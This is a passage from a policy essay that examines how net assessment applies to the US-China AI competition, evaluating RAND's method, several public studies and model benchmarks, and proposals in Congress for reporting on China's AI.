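In the third task, several weeks later, intelligence officials discuss the draft with the researchers in a two-hour video conference. The officials can correct it using secret information about a rival's progress or its plans for countermeasures. RAND added this step to avoid repeating its mistake about Soviet bombers in the 1950s. The review is also meant to guard against mirror-imaging, but two hours is a short time for the stage that deals most directly with the rival.

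### The quantum trial

RAND's published example is quantum key distribution, a way of sharing encryption keys that reveals any attempt to intercept them. Experts divided quantum science into computing, communications and sensors, and put key distribution under communications. China was clearly ahead and had already built a network linking satellites and ground stations. In one example from the assessment, China had 1,092 research units that published papers between 2016 and 2020 and 201 organisations with patents, while the United States had 523 and 59.

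The workshop participants nevertheless saw little military advantage in key distribution. It protects a message from interception but does not stop an enemy from jamming the signal, which is a major problem in many important missions. Friendly forces can also share secret keys in advance by simpler means. RAND concluded that China led in a technology of limited use to either side in the near or medium term.

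This example shows why standing and usefulness need separate tasks. A scorecard would have given China credit for its lead regardless of what the lead was useful for. But the example is a weak test of whether the method can discover anything new, because RAND chose a finding that was already public. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, had reached a similar conclusion in 2019.

### What remains of net assessment

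RAND keeps Marshall's principle that a weapon's value depends on the situation. It also brings together people from different fields and offers a diagnosis without recommending what to do about it.

The method gives much less attention to how the two sides would react to each other. Participants may think about countermeasures when they vote, and the intelligence officials look for them, but at no stage do participants work through a move, a response and a counter-response. The Strategy Bridge (2021) gives an example of what this could miss. AI can make a powerful search radar much more adaptable, but the radar would still be a poor choice against China, whose forces could detect its signals with large numbers of passive sensors.

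The method also covers the long term less fully, because its time scale, which runs to twenty years, measures when the United States could use a technology, not how the balance would change afterwards. RAND also says little about how Chinese organisations choose weapons, and consulting a varied group of American experts does not replace studying those organisations. RAND (2026) has since proposed a way to compare the choices and trade-offs that the two countries' militaries make between programmes.

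A related RAND method is closer to net assessment. Harting, Gonzales and colleagues (2024) developed it in *Comparative Analysis of U.S. and PRC Efforts to Advance Critical Military Technology* for comparisons that Congress had required in five fields, including hypersonic weapons and cyberspace. They ask why each country wants the technology, judge its usefulness against that country's own military problems, and analyze countermeasures as a separate task. Unlike Marshall, however, they also recommend what the Pentagon should do, and their method lists each side's countermeasures instead of playing out several rounds of action and response.

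### A sketch: finding missile launchers with AI

Suppose the Pentagon wanted to assess a system that searches satellite and drone images for mobile missile launchers. Experts would first divide the system into the sensors, the recognition model, the computers that run it, and the links to the people who decide whether to fire. For the model, they would ask how many launchers it finds and how often it raises a false alarm.

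False alarms matter a great deal because launchers are rare. In an area with 20 launchers and 9,980 other vehicles, a model that recognises 90 per cent of launchers and mistakes 1 per cent of other vehicles for them would flag 18 launchers and about 100 other vehicles. Only about 15 per cent of its alarms would be correct. If American forces fired 60 missiles at flagged vehicles chosen at random, and every missile destroyed its target, they would destroy about nine launchers.

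To measure national standing, RAND could search for patents and papers on target recognition. Schmid similarly searched AI patents for cybersecurity terms and found the United States and China roughly level by 2017. The results would be less informative for target recognition, because armies keep their best systems secret and performance depends heavily on their collections of military images, which don't appear in patents or papers. Intelligence agencies would have to supply most of the evidence.

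At the workshop, the same software might score 2 for monitoring launchers in peacetime and 4 for hunting them during a war over Taiwan. Participants would also need to consider how China would respond. RAND's *Military Deception* (2019) argues that AI may aid deception more than it helps commanders who hope to see everything on the battlefield.

If China deployed 100 decoys that the model flagged as often as real launchers, they would produce another 90 false alarms. Fewer than 9 per cent of the model's alarms would then be correct, and the 60 missiles would destroy about five launchers instead of nine. To get back to nine, American developers would have to cut the share of ordinary vehicles that the model mistakes for launchers from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent.

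A wargame could capture this sequence, which a single vote cannot. *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence* (Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues, 2020) adapted a commercial tabletop game to study small battles between American and Russian forces with autonomous or AI-assisted vehicles. A similar game about missile launchers could run over several turns, with the Chinese team placing decoys and the American team changing how it searches.

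### The strain of a general-purpose technology

RAND's method works best for a technology with clear boundaries, such as a hypersonic missile, which has a speed, a range and a few uses. *Ethics in Global Competition Over Military AI* (Black, 2025) describes AI as a family of general-purpose technologies, comparable to the combustion engine or the internet. A dozen technologies chosen by experts could not represent everything an army might do with AI.

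The Pentagon's plans show how wide the subject is. Michael (2026), in *Science and Technology Posture*, told Congress that the department had cut its critical technology areas from fourteen to six. One of these, applied AI, covers combat, intelligence and office work. He said an Army corps had used AI to write a complete operations order for an exercise in six weeks instead of the usual six to nine months. Michael was promoting his own department's programme, and speed does not prove the order was good. Faster planning could still matter in almost any war, and it would be easy to overlook in a workshop about weapons.

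Many of AI's effects also appear in other technologies, such as radars and missiles, which RAND assessed in separate workshops. The MIT Security Studies Program's *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* describes a report on four contests: quantity against quality, hiding against finding, central against local command, and attack against defence in cyberspace. One advance can change several of these at once. Better target-finding software directly affects the contest between hiding and finding, but it could also affect the one between quantity and quality by making large numbers of cheap drones more useful.

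AI also has effects outside the armed forces. MITRE's *Science and Technology Net Assessment and Competitive Strategy* (2023) considers geopolitical gains like those Britain and later the United States made from industrial revolutions. RAND's scale records only military advantage, so an AI system could score low even if it made a rival much richer and, in time, better able to pay for its forces.

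The pace of AI makes this method harder to apply. RAND's experts start work months before the workshop, and the shortest category on the method's time scale is one to two years, during which several generations of frontier models may appear. Schmid and colleagues recommend rechecking the findings as conditions change. For AI, the researchers would probably have to repeat the technical work several times a year, but they could revise the military situations and the study of Chinese organisations less often.

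## Do public studies of the AI balance meet the standard?

RAND's published report gives no results for AI, so outsiders comparing the United States and China have to rely on other public studies. These range from evaluations of single models to surveys that cover subjects as varied as power stations and job losses. Seven tests, taken from the practice of Marshall and his successors, help show how close a study comes to being a net assessment.

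1. Both sides: do the authors examine the United States as carefully as China, including American weaknesses?
2. Objective: do they state what each side wants to achieve, and judge asymmetries against that?
3. Responses: do they trace how one side's moves change what the other does?
4. Trends: do they follow changes over years?
5. Use: do they cover how companies, government departments and armies use the technology?
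6. Scenarios: do they work through different courses of events to see whether their judgement still holds?
7. Diagnosis: do they describe the contest before recommending what to do about it?

A study could pass all seven tests and still be wrong, since the record of Marshall's office does not prove that the method produces better forecasts. The tests are more useful for identifying what a study leaves out.

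### Verdicts on the whole contest

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018 to work out how the United States should use AI for its security and stay ahead of its rivals. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, chaired the commission. In its final report, published in March 2021, the commission concluded that "America is not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era" and called for the armed forces to be ready for AI by 2025.

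The commission was frank about American weaknesses and paid close attention to whether government departments could recruit the people and buy the software they needed, a question many later studies neglect. But its main purpose was to recommend policy, and much of its very long report was plans for action, some with draft laws. It proposed a White House council on technology competition and $32 billion a year in federal spending on AI research. Spending was still well below that level in July 2026, according to SCSP's *Comments of the Special Competitive Studies Project* (2026).

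The commission finished its work twenty months before the release of ChatGPT and before the chip controls of October 2022, so its report is now better evidence of what Americans feared in 2021 than of how the two countries compare now.

Schmidt founded the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a think tank run by the commission's former executive director, Ylli Bajraktari. In 2022 SCSP compared the United States and China in twelve areas of technology, and updated the comparison in its *Gaps Analysis 2025 Report* (2025). One aim was to demonstrate what the proposed White House council could produce, so SCSP had an interest in showing that such comparisons are useful.

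The part on AI, SCSP's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), rates both the present balance and its direction "contested", each with moderate confidence. As American strengths, SCSP cites private investment almost nine times China's in 2023, 897 new AI companies that year, and a continuing ability to attract the best researchers. But it also says that American output of AI patents and publications was starting to slip, and that China had more developers of large language models than any other country.

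"Contested" could mean either that the evidence shows the two countries are nearly level or that the evidence conflicts and nobody can tell who is ahead. An official would want to watch for small changes in the first case and pay for better information in the second. SCSP's text does not make clear which meaning applies. It describes Chinese models as competing with "second-tier" American frontier models, but later puts leading Chinese open models on a par with closed American ones. Both statements may be true of different models, but they leave the size of the gap unclear.

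SCSP also names two "wildcards": whether China can use open-source AI to get around its chip shortage, and whether the United States can find enough electricity for its data centres. These are well chosen, because each concerns one country's main weakness. But SCSP leaves both questions open and does not work out whether the balance would still be contested if, say, the United States solved its electricity problem and China did not solve its chip problem.

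In a May 2026 assessment for companies, JPMorganChase's analysts judged which country was ahead, and which way the balance was moving, in seven areas: policy, hardware, models and software, energy, finance, socioeconomic effects, and military and security matters. They concluded that the United States has a meaningful overall lead, but a narrower and more fragile one than most people think, and that China is gaining ground in the areas where gains are hardest to reverse. They acknowledged that their scorecard simplifies and depends on their own judgement.

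The bank covers American weaknesses well, including dependence on foreign suppliers, a shortage of electricity and the risk that investment in AI is a bubble. It ends each section with a short list of signs to watch. Its analysts also explain how the seven areas affect each other. For example, a shortage of electricity limits how much hardware a country can run, and wider use of models produces data for training later ones.

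Most of these links are within one country, though the bank does say that China's hold on critical minerals has made Washington reluctant to retaliate in trade disputes. A fuller account would go on to consider, for example, how quickly the United States could find other suppliers and what China would do in the meantime.

The overall verdict is harder to defend. The bank itself argues that the two countries have different theories of how to win, with the United States betting on the most capable models and China on widespread use. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* describes a similar split, in which Americans expect frontier AI to transform productivity soon while China makes narrower investments in manufacturing and consumer services. If the two countries are pursuing different things, nobody can say who has the overall lead without deciding which theory is right. The lead in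 chips and models counts for most under the American theory but for less under the Chinese one, in which case the overall lead might disappear.

The claim about gains that are hard to reverse is only partly convincing. It fits power stations and transmission lines, which last for decades, better than it fits open models, where American companies could quickly challenge China's lead.

### Measuring the models

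JPMorganChase also concluded that the gap between American and Chinese models is narrower than benchmarks suggest. CAISI, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published almost the opposite finding the same month.

CAISI asks a much narrower question than the bank does. It compares a particular Chinese model with American ones in ability, security and safeguards. By DeepSeek's own results, its V4 Pro model was about as capable as American models released two months earlier, but CAISI found it performed more like GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

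Much of the difference comes from the choice of tests. DeepSeek chose which results to publish, whereas CAISI committed to its tests in advance and included some that developers cannot see. On PortBench, an unpublished test of rewriting software in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 78. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of difficult science questions, V4 Pro scored 90 and GPT-5.5 scored 96. Developers can tune a model to a public test, and differences in ability can be hard to detect when scores are this close to the maximum.

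CAISI combines the tests into one rating, on which GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro 800. Every 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten, so the ratio of the two models' odds is

10^((1,260 − 800)/400) ≈ 14.

If V4 Pro has an even chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 therefore solves it about 93 per cent of the time.

The bank and CAISI could both be right, because they define the gap differently. The bank's analysts consider market share, engineering talent and influence over technical standards, while CAISI counts the tasks that models solve. A cheap model may sell very well even if it is eight months behind the leading models in ability.

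Two months later, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) examined an open-weight model that the Beijing company Z.ai had released in June. It found the model about equal to an American model from December 2025 in overall ability and to one from February 2026 in cyber operations, which implies lags of about six and four months. Z.ai had placed its model between Anthropic's recent Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on standard coding tests, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

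CAISI tried to be fair to the Chinese models. It ran them on its own computers with the settings their developers recommended, and it reproduced some of the developers' results to check that it had set them up correctly. For mathematics it used a prompt from Z.ai, and scores were 5 to 10 per cent lower without it. It also reported that V4 Pro was cheaper to use than a comparable American model on five of seven tests.

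CAISI's overall rating still depends on a judgement about what matters. For V4 Pro, CAISI gave equal weight to five areas: cyber operations, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. A general worried about attacks on power stations would give cyber operations more than a fifth of the weight, and can do so because CAISI publishes the results of each test.

The joint British and American evaluation of Kimi K3 in July tested cyber operations in more depth. UK AISI and CAISI gave models a simulated company network and measured how far they got through a 32-step attack, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most successful models completed it six and seven times.

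In a separate test with 41 software weaknesses, Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its choice on the target, while the best models did so in 20 cases on average. This is strong evidence of an American lead in one military skill. But the simulated network had no active defenders, and models were not penalised for setting off alarms, so the results show what a model could do to a weakly defended company, not how a cyber conflict would go.

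The results of even careful tests vary with the set-up. In the joint evaluation, GLM-5.2 scored 24 per cent on ExploitBench, the test with 41 weaknesses. In CAISI's own report earlier that month, it had scored 21.4 per cent, with a margin of error of 0.9. The difference is nearly three times that margin, probably because the set-up had changed in some way. Small gaps between models tested on different occasions are therefore weak evidence that one model is better than another.

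CAISI provides little information about use. Its evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking counted downloads from the website Hugging Face and found that the model had only a tenth as many in its first month as DeepSeek R1 had. Downloads are a rough guide to developers' interest, but they don't measure use, since a company may download a model once and serve millions of customers with it, or download it fifty times for experiments and never deploy it.

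### How Chinese institutions respond

Studying a rival's organisations was central to Marshall's approach, and Williams gives the best account of China's among these studies. He asks how Xi intends to make China the leading power in science and technology, and how the United States should respond. He concludes that China is already a peer competitor in AI, and that the United States must innovate faster, spread AI throughout the country, and use export controls and investment restrictions strategically.

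Williams borrows the sociologist Ya-Wen Lei's idea of a "bird cage". The state builds the cage and feeds the new birds, industries such as AI and robotics, while pushing aside older, low-technology industries. Local officials who attract the right industries can expect promotion. Xi rose this way himself, benefiting from the growth of internet companies when he governed Zhejiang province.

His main example is Hefei, whose leaders began moving city resources into high-technology manufacturing in 2008. Hefei now has twelve government-backed venture capital funds, offers companies generous property deals and recruits graduates from the University of Science and Technology of China. It has become a centre for electric vehicles and quantum computing.

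These incentives would make Chinese support for chip companies hard to reverse. Marshall and Loftus reasoned the same way about Soviet air defence. But Hefei is a success, and an assessor would also need to know how many cities copied its methods and ended up with empty factories. Williams himself is unsure whether the Chinese model can succeed if the United States and its allies block technology transfer.

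His treatment of the two sides is uneven. Of the three subjects he sets out to analyse, one is American policy and the other two are Xi's strategy and the Chinese AI sector. American cities, universities and companies also have habits that affect how quickly the country can respond, and they deserve the same scrutiny as Hefei. He also lists economic growth, military change, digital sovereignty, biosecurity and deterrence together as aims of the competition, though a lead that helps with one may do little for another.

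### Studies that claim the name

No public study seems to present itself as a net assessment of AI as a whole. SCSP's *Publications* uses the phrase "strategic net assessment" for three of its 2026 reports, on autonomous vehicles, quantum technology and small nuclear reactors. The autonomous vehicle report is the closest to the subject, since AI drives the vehicles. It found that the United States had better technology but was losing the benefit because it lacked industrial capacity and supportive regulation.

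SCSP's reason for doing this work is close to the original case for net assessment. SCSP complains in its *Project Overview* that American intelligence agencies have a mandate to study only the Chinese side, and that most public indices cover one part of the picture, such as research or investment. RAND analysts had similarly divided knowledge when they overestimated Soviet bombers. SCSP's stated precedent is the Office of Technology Assessment, which Congress authorised in 1972 and later closed, but Marshall's office was a closer one.

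SCSP chooses measures that suit the technology, weights them by importance, collects data, scores both countries from 1 to 5, judges which way each measure is moving, and calculates a weighted score. It does this for five categories: innovation, industrial capacity, market, talent and national leverage (how well a government uses its policies and alliances). It does not add the five scores into a total, because that would require assumptions about how much each category matters. It still considers naming an overall leader, based on how many categories each country leads and by how much.

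SCSP gives a measure less weight if the data behind it are poor. This keeps unreliable figures from having too much influence, but it could mislead because it also treats poorly measured factors as less important.

Suppose a category contains two equally important measures, civilian use and military use, each with a weight of 3. The United States scores 4 for civilian use and 2 for military use, and China scores 3 and 4. China leads on the weighted average, 3.5 to 3. If the analyst then cuts the weight of military use to 1 because Chinese military data are poor, the United States leads 3.5 to 3.25, even though neither country has changed. A net assessor would keep the weight, give the uncertain score as a range, and tell the reader that more information is needed to determine who leads.

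None of the six steps covers how either country would respond to the other. SCSP's scorecard is therefore a more carefully designed composite index, and calling the results a net assessment overstates what the method does.

*Open-Source Assessments of AI Capabilities* (2024) uses "net assessment" for something much narrower. It examines Zhousidun, a Chinese dataset that labels important parts of American and allied warships. The researchers trained their own model on the dataset to estimate how well a Chinese system might recognise those ships. They called this "adaptive net assessment" and recommended repeating it with other datasets.

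This is a clever way to learn something about a secret capability from public evidence. But it covers one dataset and does not compare the two countries' capabilities, so it is closer to a threat assessment than a net assessment. It also risks mirror-imaging, because Chinese engineers might train a different kind of model or combine the images with secret ones. The result would help someone preparing a net assessment of naval warfare, who would also ask how the ships could hide, jam sensors or deceive the model.

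### The results

The table rates the four current studies and SCSP's scorecard method. "Partly" under scenarios means the authors either raise a possibility that could affect their conclusion or simulate part of a conflict, but do not test their view of the balance.

| Test | SCSP, AI analysis | JPMorganChase | CAISI | Williams | SCSP, scorecard method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides | Yes: strengths and weaknesses of each | Yes: includes US power shortage and possible bubble | Partly: same tests for both, but only of models | Partly: more on China than the United States | Yes: same measures for both |
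| Objective | No: does not say what leadership is for | Partly: describes two aims, then gives one verdict | Partly: separates cyber from general ability | Partly: lists several aims together | No: chooses measures to fit the technology |
| Responses | Partly: open models as an answer to chip limits | Partly: Chinese minerals and American restraint | No: compares models' abilities only | Partly: links US controls to Chinese self-reliance | No: has no step for them |
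| Trends | Partly: gives a direction, mostly from 2023–24 data | Yes: gives a direction for each area | Yes: tracks many models over time | Yes: follows Chinese policy back to 2008 and earlier | Yes: gives a direction for each measure |
| Use | No: only a brief mention of factory robots | Yes: covers diffusion and military use | No: counts downloads at most | Partly: more on funding than on use | Partly: considers commercial success |
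| Scenarios | Partly: asks two questions without answering them | Partly: lists signs to watch | Partly: simulates an attack without defenders | Partly: raises two possible outcomes | No: has no step for them |
| Diagnosis | Yes: gives no policy advice | Yes: leaves decisions to companies | Yes: gives no policy advice | Partly: recommends from the introduction onwards | Yes: scores first and advises afterwards |

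Counting the marks would repeat the mistake of a scorecard, because the importance of each test depends on the purpose. For example, neither CAISI's two "No" marks nor its lack of a verdict on the whole contest would matter to someone estimating how soon Chinese hackers might have a better tool.

### How far the authors can defend themselves

Most of these authors could reply that they never set out to do net assessment. That is a good defence for CAISI, whose stated aim for GLM-5.2 was to assess the model's abilities, security and safeguards and compare it with leading models from both countries, which it did.

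CAISI's narrow question also makes its answer easier to check. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on its own cyber tasks and found that open models trailed the leading closed models by four to seven months, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 imply a gap of about four months, at the low end of that range. The two institutes work together, so their findings are not fully independent, but their rough agreement is much better support than a single expert's opinion.

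Nobody could check SCSP's "contested" rating in the same way, because almost any mixture of good and bad news for the two countries would fit it. The bank's "fragile" rating has a similar problem. Either rating would be easier to test if SCSP and the bank had said what they expected to see within two years and what would change their minds.

The defence is weaker for JPMorganChase and SCSP because their studies claim to be comprehensive. The bank says its framework looks "more holistically" at the challenge, and SCSP calls its scorecard the best comparative framework in use. Readers can reasonably expect such studies to consider how the two countries respond to each other. SCSP deserves credit for publishing its scoring rules and admitting that its scores are subjective, which lets critics dispute individual scores.

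A different danger with narrow studies is that other people draw broad conclusions from them. When CAISI published its first evaluation of DeepSeek's models in 2025, NIST quoted Howard Lutnick, the Secretary of Commerce, as saying the report made clear that "American AI dominates". The tests could show that DeepSeek's models trailed American ones, but not who was ahead in chips, robots or military use.

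Someone could build a net assessment from many narrow studies. That would be a sensible division of labour, since people who are good at testing models rarely know how Chinese cities raise money. But a person or an office has to combine the studies, and Bracken's account of the Cold War suggests that everyone will assume somebody else is doing it.

### Why the same tests cause trouble

None of the five columns has a full "Yes" for objective, responses or scenarios, and only one has it for use. The causes differ.

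Authors mostly fail to tie their findings to an **objective** because they write for people who want different things from AI, such as a bank's clients and a think tank's readers. This tempts them to offer one general verdict. Better data would not solve this problem, but authors could give a separate answer for each objective, such as leading in cyber operations or running AI cheaply in factories.

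An objective also needs a date. ChinAI points out that the case for chip controls weakens if AI takes more than a decade to have a major effect. Two analysts could agree on every fact and still disagree about who is better placed, because one is thinking of 2028 and the other of 2040.

Studies that neglect **responses** do so mainly because of their method. Public evidence is plentiful, including the dates and terms of export controls and much of what Chinese companies did next, but a table with one column for each country has no place to record how one responds to the other. Williams uses a narrative instead, which lets him connect American restrictions with Xi's drive for self-reliance but makes it harder to estimate how large or how fast the response will be.

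**Scenarios** are a weak point in these studies, partly because they take a lot of work and usually end in several conditional answers instead of one headline finding, and partly because authors who use them often have a policy to promote. Anthropic, for example, describes one future in which the United States follows its advice and one in which it does not, which illustrates the advice without testing it.

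Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* has a more promising design. It starts with a measured comparison of China with the United States and its G7 and other partners, then imagines a "winning" and a "game over" future in 2035. Treating the partners as part of Blue makes sense because the American position in chips depends on them. But the two extreme futures leave out the mixed result that Kahl thinks most plausible, in which each country leads in different areas. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) usefully considers how AGI would affect the rivalry without first judging whether or when it will arrive.

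The studies in the table do well on **diagnosis**, partly because some come from a bank and a testing centre, which have no programme to defend. Diagnosis is harder for think tanks that exist to influence policy. CNAS's *Promethean Rivalry* (2025) examines norms of warfare, state power, bioethics and catastrophic risks. It criticises the United States for lacking a clear idea of how a democracy should use AI to govern. It then argues that near-equal capabilities would lead to a race to the bottom in standards, so the United States must seek decisive technical superiority.

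That recommendation depends on how Beijing would respond, which needs separate study. If Beijing reacted to a growing American lead by cutting its own safety testing, the pursuit of superiority could increase the danger that CNAS wants to reduce. If Beijing stopped trying to catch up, the danger might fall. CNAS rates the prospects for cooperation on catastrophic risks as only medium-low, though that is the highest rating among its four areas.

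A lack of reliable data is the main obstacle to meeting the test of **use**. JPMorganChase notes that companies, like governments, have little incentive to reveal their progress or problems. Surveys of companies also give very different answers, such as the earlier figures of 15 and 83 per cent for Chinese adoption. In The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model*, Carlos Perez of the security company TrustedSec says that China runs models that are not publicly available, so the real gap could be smaller or larger than public comparisons suggest. The same article argues that a small lead in models means little militarily, because armed forces take years to absorb AI.

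Better methods could recover some of the missing information. SCSP and the data company Datenna used procurement records from 2024 and 2025 to trace links between state funding, companies and the Chinese military in quantum technology. Researchers could try the same with AI, although a software contract would not show whether officers trusted the software enough to use it.

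## What a full net assessment of AI would require

Better research could fill some of the gaps in the public studies, but many of the most important facts about AI are secret. RAND's work on Soviet bombers in the 1950s shows how much one missing fact can distort an estimate. To use invented numbers, suppose the analysts expected 80 of 100 bombers to reach the United States, but engine failures would have stopped all but 20. Their estimate would have been four times too high, and more careful work on air defences or flight paths would not have corrected it.

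The officials who knew about the engines could have helped without explaining how they knew, by reading RAND's draft and telling the analysts only that their figure for arriving bombers was more than twice what it should have been. An AI assessor could ask everyone who holds relevant secrets whether they know anything that would change a draft conclusion. Some of them would refuse to answer, because even a "yes" reveals something. But a refusal would warn the assessor to be less confident.

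### The hidden part of the gap

Private companies hold much of the missing knowledge about AI, and a good deal of it concerns the United States, whereas in the bomber case the US government held the missing fact and it concerned the rival. Anthropic's staff, for example, were using Mythos Preview about two months before selected partners got it. Companies also keep quiet about their training methods, their failed experiments and how much AI speeds up their own research. A method that halves the computing needed for a given result could help a country as much as doubling its chips, and outsiders might see no sign of it for months. Chinese companies have their own unreleased models, and the Chinese army may have systems that no outsider has tested.

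A simple formula shows how much this matters. The real gap in months between the best American and Chinese models is

G = L + u − c,

where L is the lag between released models, u is how far the best unreleased American models are ahead of the released ones, and c is the same figure for China. On Epoch AI's index, L was between 4.4 and 5.3 months in July 2026. Suppose that u could be anything from one to six months and c anything from zero to four. The real gap could then be as small as 1.4 months or as large as 11.3.

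Perfect tests of the released models would barely narrow the range. Even if they showed that L was exactly five months, the range would still run from 2 to 11 months. Learning that u was exactly three months would shrink it to between 3.4 and 8.3 months, about half its original width. American officials can learn u much more easily than c, because the companies are in the United States and several of them want government contracts. The easiest way to improve an estimate of the gap with China may therefore be to ask American companies about their own models.

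### Who holds the data

| What the assessor needs | Who knows, in the United States | Who knows, in China | What open sources offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number and quality of AI chips | Chip sellers and cloud companies | Huawei, chip factories, smugglers | Good estimates for the United States, wide ranges for China |
| Ability of released models | Anyone who tests them | Anyone who tests them | Nearly everything |
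| Ability of unreleased models | AI companies | AI companies, perhaps the army | Hints |
| Effect of AI on the speed of AI research | AI companies | AI companies | A few company statements |
| Electricity for data centres | Utilities and data centre owners | State grid companies | Good figures on supply, weaker ones on use |
| Use in the economy | Employers and cloud companies | Employers and cloud companies | Surveys that disagree |
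| Military use | The armed services | The army and its suppliers | Contracts, exercises, some reports to Congress |
| Habits and plans of organisations | Officials and company boards | Party leaders, ministries, cities | Budgets, speeches, career records |

An assessor can get most of the necessary information on released models and electricity from public sources, and a fair amount on organisations. Research on organisations is slow, but it depends more on people who read Chinese than on secret information. Intelligence agencies could add the most on Chinese chip production, unreleased Chinese models and the Chinese army.

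American use of AI is hard to measure. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) reported in November that Chinese open-weight models are already in wide use across the American economy but that much of this use is hard to track. A company that downloads a model and runs it on its own machines has no reason to tell anyone. The US government therefore does not know how much American business depends on Chinese technology, and intelligence collection in China could not fill this gap in its knowledge of Blue.

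The Pentagon's knowledge of its own AI also has gaps. The defence policy act for fiscal year 2026 requires a team of officials to assess the department's major AI systems by January 2028. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) point out in *The NDAA*, a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, that a system counts as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year. Systems still in research or testing do not count. An assessor who relied on this review could therefore miss the most powerful tools, which may have only a few users, for example in a unit that attacks computer networks.

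Congress gets better information about autonomous weapons. The Pentagon must report every year until the end of 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys. If it waives its usual review of such a weapon, it must tell the defence committees within 30 days, describing the weapon and giving the reason for the waiver. These reports would help a net assessor see how fast American forces are adopting AI, although a list of approved weapons is weak evidence of whether soldiers can use them well.

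Collecting companies' secrets in one place would create a target for Chinese spies. For most purposes, an assessor would need only test results, the amount of computing used and a measure of research speed. These would be much less useful to a thief than a model's weights or training recipe, which an assessor does not need. The companies also have an interest in what the assessment concludes. A developer that wants tighter chip controls might exaggerate Chinese progress, and one that fears regulation might play down its own. Government testers should therefore run some of the tests themselves.

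### What Congress has asked for

In August 2026 two senators, Jon Husted, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced the most detailed proposal so far. The U.S. Senate's *China AI Power Report Act* would require the Commerce and State Departments to report on China's AI within 180 days of enactment, and then every year for three years. It lists sixteen areas:

1. AI chips
2. Factories that make processors
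3. Factories that make memory
4. Chipmaking tools
5. Chip design software
6. AI models
7. Research
8. Public funding and investment
9. Total computing capacity
10. Humanoid robots
11. Applications
12. Regulation and official goals
13. Work on global standards
14. Use of computing power abroad
15. Smuggled chips
16. The effectiveness of American export controls

This is a very good list of what to find out about Red. The departments would have to describe how the army, the security services, banks, schools, hospitals and power grids use the most important models, which would help with the question that public studies handle worst. They would estimate what share of China's computing power comes from smuggled chips and cover trends over at least five years in chips, chipmaking tools and design software. They would also examine the Communist Party's stated and implied goals, and Chinese efforts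 to prevent people from losing control of AI, a danger both countries share.

The bill would also require each report to say publicly, as far as secrecy allows, how many AI chips leading Chinese companies made in the past year and how many they will probably make in the next. Anyone could then check each forecast against the result in the following report. With four reports, outsiders could check three forecasts, which is more than they can check from Marshall's office, whose record is secret.

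Nine of the sixteen areas concern chips, computing power or the controls on them. The bill's origin helps explain this. The U.S. House of Representatives' earlier *China AI Power Report Act* (2025), introduced in November, would have the Commerce Department alone write the report, and its opening section says Congress needs the information to keep export controls up to date. That purpose is reasonable but narrower than judging the whole competition.

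The American side gets much less attention. The departments would have to compare Chinese statistics with those of America and partner countries only "where applicable". They would also compare China's most important models with the best American ones in cyber operations, biology and AI research. But they would not have to study American shortages of electricity, how quickly American businesses and armed forces adopt AI, or how an American move might change Chinese behaviour. The only area that deals with interaction is the effect of export controls. There the departments would also have to make recommendations, so the same document would diagnose the problem and propose policy.

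Limited access would also make it harder to compare models. The departments may consult private companies, but the bill gives them no power to demand information. It also requires them to study whether Beijing makes its own AI developers disclose information or hand over models to the government. If Beijing does, Chinese officials could know more about their own country's models than the Americans who write the report know about theirs.

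Some of the other data may not exist. For example, the departments would have to state how much text each important Chinese model processes worldwide. Nobody can count this for an open-weight model, so an accurate report would give a range or say that the figure is unknown.

In spring 2026 the House Appropriations Committee released a draft spending bill with a shorter request, for a report from the State Department. Dang writes in *US lawmakers move to mandate first comprehensive review of China’s AI capabilities* that the department would report within 180 days of enactment on China's progress towards AI that can do research and improve itself without human help. It would also compare Chinese systems with American ones from the same period, compare the two countries' approaches to safety, and name China's leading AI companies.

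This draft covers less than the Senate bill but firmly requires the comparison with the United States. It also focuses on automated research, which could change the balance more than anything else on either list. The committee wants the department to use independent, publicly available benchmarks, but a company that automates its research will probably do so first with models that the public cannot use. A report that relied on those benchmarks could therefore miss the automation it was meant to detect.

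Another proposal in Congress is for a National Intelligence Estimate, which gives the joint judgement of the American intelligence agencies on a question. Such an estimate could draw on intercepted messages and human sources that the Commerce and State Departments might never see. But by custom the agencies do not assess American forces, so they would produce a better threat assessment, and someone else would still have to assess the American side.

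The fiscal 2026 defence act also created an AI Futures Steering Committee in the Pentagon, under the deputy secretary of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Its report to Congress is due on 31 January 2027. The committee must forecast the development of advanced AI, work out how it would affect American commands, and study the technology, operations and doctrine of US adversaries, including any pursuit of AGI. This brings it closer than the others to examining both sides, at least in military matters.

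The committee also has to write the Pentagon's policy for adopting advanced AI and a strategy for overseeing it. Most of its members run the services and programmes that the policy would affect, so they would find it hard to report that their own department was adopting AI badly and might describe the threat in a way that suited their plans. Basumallik and colleagues add that the committee has no staff or budget of its own and has to meet only once every three months. Depending on when it started, it might have met three or four times before the report was due.

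By the end of June, there was no public sign of whether the Pentagon had met the 1 April deadline for setting up the committee. The law did not require an announcement, so this silence is weak evidence of neglect. In March, Senator Jim Banks had asked Hegseth in a letter for a briefing on the committee and suggested that it look at competition with China. The committee will continue until the end of 2027, so it would have eleven months to correct a thin first report if Congress kept asking about it.

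### Where the proposals stand

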